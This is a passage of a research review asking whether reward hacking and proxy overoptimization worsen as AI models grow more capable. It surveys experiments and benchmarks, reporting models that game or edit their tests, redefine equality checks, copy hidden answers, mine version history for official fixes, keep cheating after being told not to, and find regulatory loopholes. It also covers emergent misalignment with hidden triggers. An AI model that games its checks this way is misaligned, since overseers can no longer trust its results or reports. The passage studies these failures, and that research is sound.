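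### Which assumptions guarantee a warning?

In the best-of-$n$ models, a strong search is many weak searches put together. The best of 1,000 options is the best among the winners of 100 separate searches of ten options each. Testers could therefore find what the strong search would have chosen by running the weak searches and keeping the highest-scoring winner. If one option in a thousand has a glitch, examining about 3,000 options gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether in one search or in 300 searches of ten.

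This works only if the stronger system draws from the same pool of options as the weaker one. A machine that learns a new law of physics, or how to build other machines, gains plans that were not in that pool, so no number of weak searches would have found them.

When a policy space grows continuously, whether true value changes gradually or suddenly also depends on the shape of the proxy. If the proxy score is continuous and the policy space is compact, a standard result in optimization implies that the best attainable score changes continuously too. The plan that achieves it can still jump. If the score is also strictly concave, so that it has a single peak, and the policy space stays convex, the best plan moves continuously. True value then passes through every intermediate level as it falls, assuming that it also depends continuously on the plan. If the score has two separate peaks, the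 system switches from one to the other as soon as the second becomes higher. True value may collapse at that moment even though the proxy score doesn't jump.

| Assumption | True value as optimization increases | What tests on weaker systems can find |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal value and error | Keeps rising | A growing gap but no growing harm |
| Independent, heavy-tailed error and light-tailed value | Eventually returns to average | Rare glitches, if testers examine enough options |
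| Competition for resources, with continuous changes | Can rise and then fall below its starting point | An early decline, if testers measure what the proxy omits |
| New kinds of plan, or a jump between separate peaks | Can drop at any moment | Possibly nothing |

The graded claim therefore doesn't follow from optimization alone. Its defenders need to show that error and value depend on each other in a harmful way, or that the proxy competes with what it leaves out. Researchers can look for both in existing systems. The threshold claim requires only that a strong system has new kinds of plan, or that the proxy has a second peak that weak systems never reach. Such a failure is mathematically possible, but the mathematics doesn't show how likely it is.

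## Do the predicted failures grow with capability in controlled experiments?

Mathematically, whether the graded claim holds depends on facts about real systems, such as whether a proxy competes with what it leaves out. Since 2022, researchers have studied this by giving systems a flawed proxy, making the systems more capable or having them optimize the proxy harder, and measuring how far the result drifts from the intended one.

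Three different changes can make a system cheat more often, and people often confuse them:

- Opportunity. The task offers a shortcut. A coding agent that can edit its own tests has one that an agent with hidden tests lacks.
- Ability. The system can find the shortcut and carry it out.
- Inclination. The system takes a shortcut that it could have left alone.

The graded claim predicts that more capable models will be better at finding shortcuts, and it assumes that models tend to use the shortcuts they find. A strong model that finds a shortcut and doesn't use it is therefore much better evidence against the claim than a weak model that never finds one.

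### What happens when an agent learns from a flawed reward?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. They built on four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these simulations, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

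One traffic task produced edge instantiation on a small scale. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. The agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because some people never left the ramp.

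| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | |
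| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No | |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell with larger networks under five of the nine proxies, which is evidence against the view that optimizing a flawed goal harder is fairly harmless. In the second Riverraid task, the proxy and the goal did not conflict, because better pilots survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues chose these proxies because they were flawed, so the five-in-nine rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary engineering mistakes cause harm.

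The experiments also varied capability in ways other than network size. With the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, network size made no difference, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The sudden falls matter for the threshold claim because anyone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have missed them. Merging and stopping on the ramp look like the two separate peaks described in the previous section, with larger networks switching to the second. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have revealed the problem either, since it was strongly positive in most of the tasks. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with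 those of a trusted agent, but each detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task.

These agents were tiny, so a sharp threshold can occur far below the capability level that worried Yudkowsky. The direction of the change supports the graded claim, but even a system just short of failure may show no precursors.

### What happens when the same model is pushed harder?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, either with reinforcement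 learning or by picking whichever of $n$ answers the proxy scored highest, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fit the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimization reverses it. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

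A curve that never turned down would have been evidence against the graded claim. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would have produced such a curve, so the fall shows that the proxies' errors were of a worse kind. Gao and colleagues also made the kind of advance prediction Ngo had asked for. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. But they had found the formula by trying several on their data, so its success supports the curve rather than any general theory of optimizers.

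Some training methods adjust a language model directly from people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for these methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The decline is less universal than the widening gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula says that performance grows roughly in proportion to

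$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Past a certain point, more optimization brings no further gain, but in this formula it does no damage either. More data raises the ceiling slowly. A million comparisons instead of a thousand would raise it by a factor of about 1.4.

Researchers can also vary the pressure using coding agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, such as sorting or filtering in a database. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

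An outer program then made the agents revise their code repeatedly to pass more visible tests. The gap persisted throughout, and in several set-ups the worst cases became worse with more steps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. If more search had steadily closed the gap, that would have been evidence against the graded claim.

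### Do larger models exploit the same proxy more?

Gao and colleagues expected a larger language model to exploit a fixed proxy much faster. They compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost no difference. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model began with better answers and had less to gain.

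This result counts somewhat against the simplest form of the graded claim, though two model sizes cannot establish a trend. Gao and colleagues add that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

The size of the reward model mattered more. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score held up better under optimization. Developers who enlarge both models may therefore end up with less exploitation. But a larger reward model is not always a better proxy. *HARVE* (2026) tested how often eight open reward models chose a good answer over one designed to exploit them. Their averages ranged from 68% to 84%, and a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on most kinds of attack.

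*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests scale more cleanly. It trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from one family to answer medical questions. A weak AI verifier gave them credit for each item on a checklist, and a separate panel of AI judges checked its decisions. The larger models gave better answers by the panel's standard. Exploitation of the verifier grew during training at a comparable rate at every size, measured by the share of newly credited items that the panel rejected.

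Two results contradict the prediction that failures grow with capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how alignment failures change with model size, lists an experiment on training directly from comparisons, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In the 2024 study of those training methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

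In the other result, from Zhao and colleagues, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Part of this is ordinary competence, since a weak model may try honestly to make a database's features work together and fail, and the measure counts that failure as reward hacking. But the graded claim is about the size of the gap, whatever causes it. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones delivered more of what the user wanted at the same visible score.

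Larger tasks had the opposite effect. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code needed. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. But people give stronger models bigger jobs, so in everyday use the gap might grow even if it shrinks on tasks of a fixed size.

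Some experiments find more cheating in larger models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports hacking rates on coding tasks of 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one, with no visible hacking below a threshold size. Hacking emerged only in models that also measurably understood what the evaluator would accept. This suggests that hacking depends on ability, since a model can't exploit a gap in a test it doesn't understand.

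Such thresholds may be partly predictable. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for forecasting, before reinforcement learning begins, when hacking will become detectable. Forecasts learned from reference runs captured how the onset shifted when researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate or the order of the training questions. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, some training algorithms resisted hacking better than others, and their ranking changed with model size.

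Bigger networks did much more damage in the traffic simulation than in the language experiments. One plausible reason is that the traffic agents learned everything from the proxy, while a language model has already learned a great deal from human writing before anyone optimizes it, and a larger one has learned more. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar possible explanation, that extra size may only have made their model better at imitating human demonstrations.

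### Can a test separate ability from inclination?

A model that solves a task honestly has no need to cheat, so a low cheating rate may only show that the task was easy. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. It took problems from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require 3 where the correct answer was 2. The model was told to follow the written instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating.

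The study tested eight models on two kinds of problem, short self-contained exercises and real bugs in larger software projects. When one test value was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5, the best performer on the original problems, cheated on 76% of the software problems and 2.9% of the short exercises. When the software tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

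More capable models generally cheated more, as the graded claim predicts. The trend reversed among Anthropic's models, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. A consistent fall in cheating as capability rose would have been a serious problem for the claim.

The same benchmark shows how much each of the three factors matters:

- Opportunity. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating almost to zero.
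- Ability. GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods, including redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly just edited the tests.
- Inclination. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, which told them to stop and explain the error, GPT-5's rate was 1% and o3's was 33%.

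The prompts made no significant difference to the models' results on the original exercises, so GPT-5 was no less able, and a few sentences had changed its inclination to cheat. A system that simply maximized its test score would have ignored those sentences, since cheating still produced a pass. GPT-5 therefore did not behave like the optimizer in Yudkowsky's stories on these exercises, although it cheated readily when the prompt did not rule it out.

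In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with several steps, such as analysing a server log, that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one case, o3 found and copied precomputed answers from a file that the instructions had not mentioned. Each task had a standard version and a hard one with more data and tighter limits, and the same shortcuts were available in both.

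| Model | Success on the tasks | Cheating, standard version | Cheating, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but only o3 cheated regularly on the standard version, so capability alone cannot explain the difference. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero is more informative because they share an architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well. R1-Zero's cheating rate was about 23 times higher. Equal rates would have counted against a link between optimization and cheating. Thaman warns that the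 two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

All 13 models cheated more on the hard version, although the rise for some, including Claude Opus 4.5, was too small to rule out chance. The hard version gave the same models the same opportunity to cheat and differed only in having a longer honest route, with a median of 23 steps instead of 12. A low rate of cheating on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will not cheat on hard ones.

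Difficulty can also reduce cheating when the cheating itself becomes too hard for the model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters cheated less on hard programming puzzles than on easier ones, with a highest rate of 14%. The paper's explanation is that successful cheating is harder on the hard puzzles. Difficulty seems to have the opposite effect on stronger models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models on twenty tasks, three times each, and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks.

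Short tests may also miss an ability that longer tests would reveal. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games with a planted loophole and often found it only after several wins and losses. Models that had used the loophole once almost always used it again.

### Do the failures look like optimization at all?

Edge instantiation describes a system that reliably heads for the wrong place. A model might instead fail by being erratic, with a different mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

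$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. For example, a small model might have an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. The large model is less erratic, but its incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small model.

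The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions and fixing software bugs. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent even though accuracy was about the same, so the fact that harder questions require more reasoning doesn't fully explain the pattern.

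Model size had mixed effects on coherence. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small language models to imitate the steps of an optimizer minimizing a simple mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

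If failures became more random as models grew, even with a badly flawed proxy, today's models would look like the wrong kind of system for the graded claim. Hägele and colleagues did not test this. They believe the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful flaw, since the target was the correct answer or working code. They worry that with a poorly specified objective, bias would come to dominate as models improved, and they conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

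Their result does weaken the view that models steadily pursue their own goals on long tasks. But in the reward-hacking experiments, the models that kept returning to the same loophole behaved consistently. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification. In many of these, the model described the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. Current models can therefore be erratic in general and still exploit a flawed test systematically when it rewards a particular shortcut.

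### What changes between one generation of models and the next?

In Anthropic's early comparisons of its own models, the newer models cheated less. According to an announcement of the Claude 4 models quoted in the *Zulip Chat Archive* of a mathematical software community, Claude Opus 4 wrote code that simply output the expected answers 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 69% less often. A later summary page, *Reward Hacking*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

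An outside audit, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), found a far less orderly pattern in 3,810 attempts that had passed a benchmark's tests. AI judges counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a way of cheating, an intention to use it and a connection with the grade. The judges agreed with two human reviewers on all 31 attempts that the reviewers had classified identically.

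The largest changes occurred on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. For each company, the table gives the share of passed tasks that involved a violation.

| Company | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% of 49 | Fable 5: 73% of 49 | Fable 5.1: 11% of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% of 104 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% of 104 | GPT-6 Astra: 0% of 96 |

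The results up to the middle column, taken alone, strongly support the graded claim, but the last column, which contains the newest models, shows the opposite trend. Up to the middle column, the newer models also cheated on tasks where the older ones had not. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without one, and the reverse happened only once.

Only a small part of the fall comes from how tasks are counted. A model that stops cheating may fail the task, which then drops out of its total. But the violation rate also fell on the 36 tasks that both models passed, from 67% (24 tasks) for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1.

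Most of the decline was in one shortcut, searching a project's version history for the official solution. Across five benchmarks, these violations fell from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra. Searching the history takes only a standard command, so ability probably doesn't explain the steep rise or the steep fall. The remaining explanations are inclination and opportunity, which Luo and colleagues can't separate because they did not standardize the models' access to the version history or the internet. A change in the set-up may account for part of the fall, so they decline to credit better alignment.

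Results from other tests of the same generations are mixed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 1% to 13% and then fell to zero. The rate for Anthropic's models rose slightly between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but stayed at or below 3%. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that the reward hacking users had reported in early Claude models has been "resolved in recent Claude models", which is hard to reconcile with the 73% for Fable 5.

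A rate may also be low because the model recognized the test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that models get better at telling evaluations from real use as they scale, although nobody had tested a series of models that differed only in size. But recognizing a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In *Coding or Cheating?*, one model inferred from its environment how the benchmark had copied the project and concluded that the official fix might still be in the files.

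Successive releases differ in size, training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and any training against cheating, often all at once. A change in the rate of cheating from one release to the next is therefore weak evidence that capability increases or reduces cheating. The comparison of 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models avoids most of these problems because they had the same training, but all three are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

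## What happens when a misbehaviour is forbidden or trained away?

When developers catch a model cheating, they usually tell it or train it to stop. The nearest unblocked strategy hypothesis predicts that the model will then settle on a close variant of the forbidden behaviour, and that the problem will return when the model becomes more capable. People who think repeated correction has made models safer expect a model to apply what it learns from one correction to other cases.

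If a patch stops the behaviour it was aimed at, the result can be one of three things:

- Neighbouring variant. The model does something similar that the patch doesn't cover.
- Generalization. The model gives up the behaviour and its close relatives too.
- Concealment. The behaviour survives, but the usual tests no longer reveal it. The model need not be hiding anything, because the behaviour may depend on circumstances that the tests leave out.

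In all three cases, the model passes the test that exposed the original problem, so that test doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers have to test the model for similar shortcuts to find a neighbouring variant, and in unfamiliar settings to find concealment.

### Does it help to tell a model not to cheat?

The simplest way to forbid a misbehaviour is to tell the model not to do it, but on OpenAI's o3 this sometimes had almost no effect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. METR took an AI engineering task on which o3 often cheated, added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible" effect,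 and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest effect, and METR concedes that the model could probably tell the scientific story was contrived. But o3 did not misunderstand the task. When METR showed it one of its own cheating plans from another task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time.

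An independent check, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking Like Behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 often cheated after being told not to. Instructions worked better on the short exercises in *ImpossibleBench*, where the strictest prompt greatly reduced cheating by both o3 and GPT-5. According to *Reward Hacking*, the summary of Anthropic's tests, an instruction not to cheat lowered Claude Mythos Preview's rate on impossible computer-use tasks from 13.3% to 3.8%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more with such an instruction (31.6%) than without one (24.0%). Newer models may follow these instructions better, but two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend.

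These studies measured only whether a model cheated, so none of them shows a model moving to a neighbouring variant. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in a customer-service test, according to Anthropic's account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. A policy ruled out certain modifications, and the model found an indirect route to the same result, as nearest unblocked strategy predicts. After Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to modification, the model stopped using the loophole.

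Yudkowsky expected patches to fail because concepts such as "worthless" are hard to convey to a machine. In METR's tests, o3 apparently had the concept it needed and cheated anyway. Opus 4.5 needed only a clearer statement of the policy's purpose. Modern language models learn a great deal about human intentions before anyone patches them, so getting them to act on what they have learned may be the harder problem.

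### Do models move on to the next loophole?

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of nearest unblocked strategy in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. In each of these 32, they removed the historical amendments and used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter language model to write high-scoring plans. A second model simulated the results and assigned the scores.

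The training followed Yudkowsky's story closely:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, and writes a group of plans.
2. Any plan that violates a patch earns nothing. The others earn more the better they score, with a bonus for beating the previous record.
3. Each successful exploit becomes a new written patch, which goes into the next prompt.

Under one set of rules, a traveller scored points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan included "hidden city" ticketing, in which a passenger books a longer but cheaper trip and gets off at the connection. The model also advised carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts away from such bookings. The plan exploited gaps that nine of the ten historical amendments had closed.

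Liu and colleagues usually ran ten rounds of training, but they extended five cases to 100.

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

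The model kept finding new loopholes, and many later plans reused an earlier trick, reworded to comply better with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism. Four of the five cases accumulated more than 30 patches. In the toy patch model, about ten were enough when each patch generalized even partially, so the patches in these cases seem to have generalized much less.

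The last two columns are ambiguous evidence that patching works. Three of the five cases reached their best score by round 12, which could mean that the patches helped. But the nearest unblocked strategy hypothesis also predicts falling scores, because a thorough search that loses its best plan is left with a lower-scoring one. In four of the five cases, no plan passed at the end. The patches may have closed every loophole that the model could still find, or there may have been so many patches that even an honest plan would break one.

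Liu and colleagues made plans lose up to 20 times as many points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

They also compared the order of the model's discoveries with the history of American drug-patent law. The first patch closed a loophole that let drug companies repeatedly delay a generic competitor by 30 months. Congress had closed the same loophole in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court had opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. This fits Yudkowsky's observation about businesses and regulation, though the model may have learned about these cases from its original training data.

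These results are good evidence that neighbouring variants of a misbehaviour occur when a system keeps earning points for them. They are weaker evidence about AI systems in general, because the reward never measured whether a plan respected the purpose of the rules and so gave the model no training to respect it. Also, an AI judge decided which plans counted as loopholes, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases.

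A similar pattern appeared, much less often, when a stronger model had rules to follow. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods, and forbade them to use data from the benchmarks that would score their work. A review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In ten of these, the agent wrote new training data in the format of a benchmark. In 26, it resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers did not report any method from these 39 attempts.

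### When does a correction generalize?

Chen and colleagues had those agents work on ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and built on whatever scored best. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if a method failed to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

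The best methods closed 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for flattery. The agents had optimized those scores directly, so Chen and colleagues ran three further tests:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- In conversations of up to five turns, with scenarios that an AI auditor invented, the corrected models did better in almost every case.
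- The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to larger models, with up to 4.7 times as many parameters.

This is the best evidence for the rival view. If each patch had only pushed the model toward a similar misbehaviour, the new benchmarks and the auditor should often have found it. The breadth of the training seems to have mattered, since optimizing against a single benchmark did not produce a correction that generalized. Patching one example at a time is closer to optimizing against a single benchmark than to the broader training.

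But the unseen benchmarks were close to the originals, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose new scenarios or formats that tested the same mechanism. For example, a model may lie because someone pressures it or because someone tells it to, and they note that a fix for one need not work for the other. Their reward-hacking experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model, and its unseen test consisted of choices between reward and ethics in text adventures. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a strong coding agent would stop exploiting its tests.

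Correcting one misbehaviour may also reduce closely related ones, but the effect may weaken for others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded flattery. Training it to flatter raised its gaming of coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. A detector trained on flattery worked nearly as well on needlessly long answers, but detectors carried over less well to or from coding. Corrections showed the same pattern as detectors.

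Penalizing cheating on one task can also reduce it on others. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers subtracted points whenever they detected cheating on number puzzles that a model solved by writing code. As they increased the penalty, the model's cheating rate also fell on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. Filtering cheating examples out of the earlier training data worked even better on the original puzzles, keeping cheating near zero.

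The penalties in *Countdown-Code* succeeded where the patches of Liu and colleagues did not. One likely reason is that the puzzles have a true score, so the researchers could penalize any solution that passed the visible test without solving the problem. Liu and colleagues closed one loophole at a time, and the others still earned reward. The true score also gave the *Countdown-Code* researchers a complete specification of what they wanted, and Yudkowsky's prediction applies only where the makers lack one.

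Automation may reduce the human effort needed for broad corrections. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, this closed 65% of the safety gap on their automated audit. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

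### Can a fix only look complete?

After some corrections, a model passes the usual tests but still misbehaves on slightly different ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied a side effect of training called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour starts misbehaving much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis.

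One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad training data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the prompt also asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the training data.

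Another remedy is to retrain the model on good data. After retraining on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model that had been trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions and 0.41% misaligned answers with the Python format. Some misalignment is still hidden from the standard questions, but not much. In earlier experiments without this retraining, coding cues raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, though the prompts were different.

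Anthropic studied a more realistic setting and found that more of the misbehaviour remained after training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. Dubiński and colleagues report that chat-based safety training removed the misbehaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training apparently taught the model how to behave in conversations like those it had practised on.

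The same Anthropic experiment tested a stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to misbehave during training. If a dataset contains programs that pass only the visible test, Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction asking for such programs. The model can then learn to write them when asked instead of all the time. People leave the instruction out when they later use the model.

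In Anthropic's experiment, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, and the company began using it to train Claude. The reduction is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that learns to cheat must also become misaligned in other ways. It also suggests that how a model interprets an act affects how much learning that act changes its other behaviour.

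However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to convey the same permission by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then trained the model on coding problems with faulty tests, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

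An inoculated model may also still be capable of the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues, in another 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found it easy to bring back with a prompt such as "You are evil." Dubiński and colleagues then found triggers that nobody would think to avoid. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, nearly all the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even when a question used the distinctive format of those 90 examples. With the training instruction restored, they called themselves Hitler almost every time. They also did so at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

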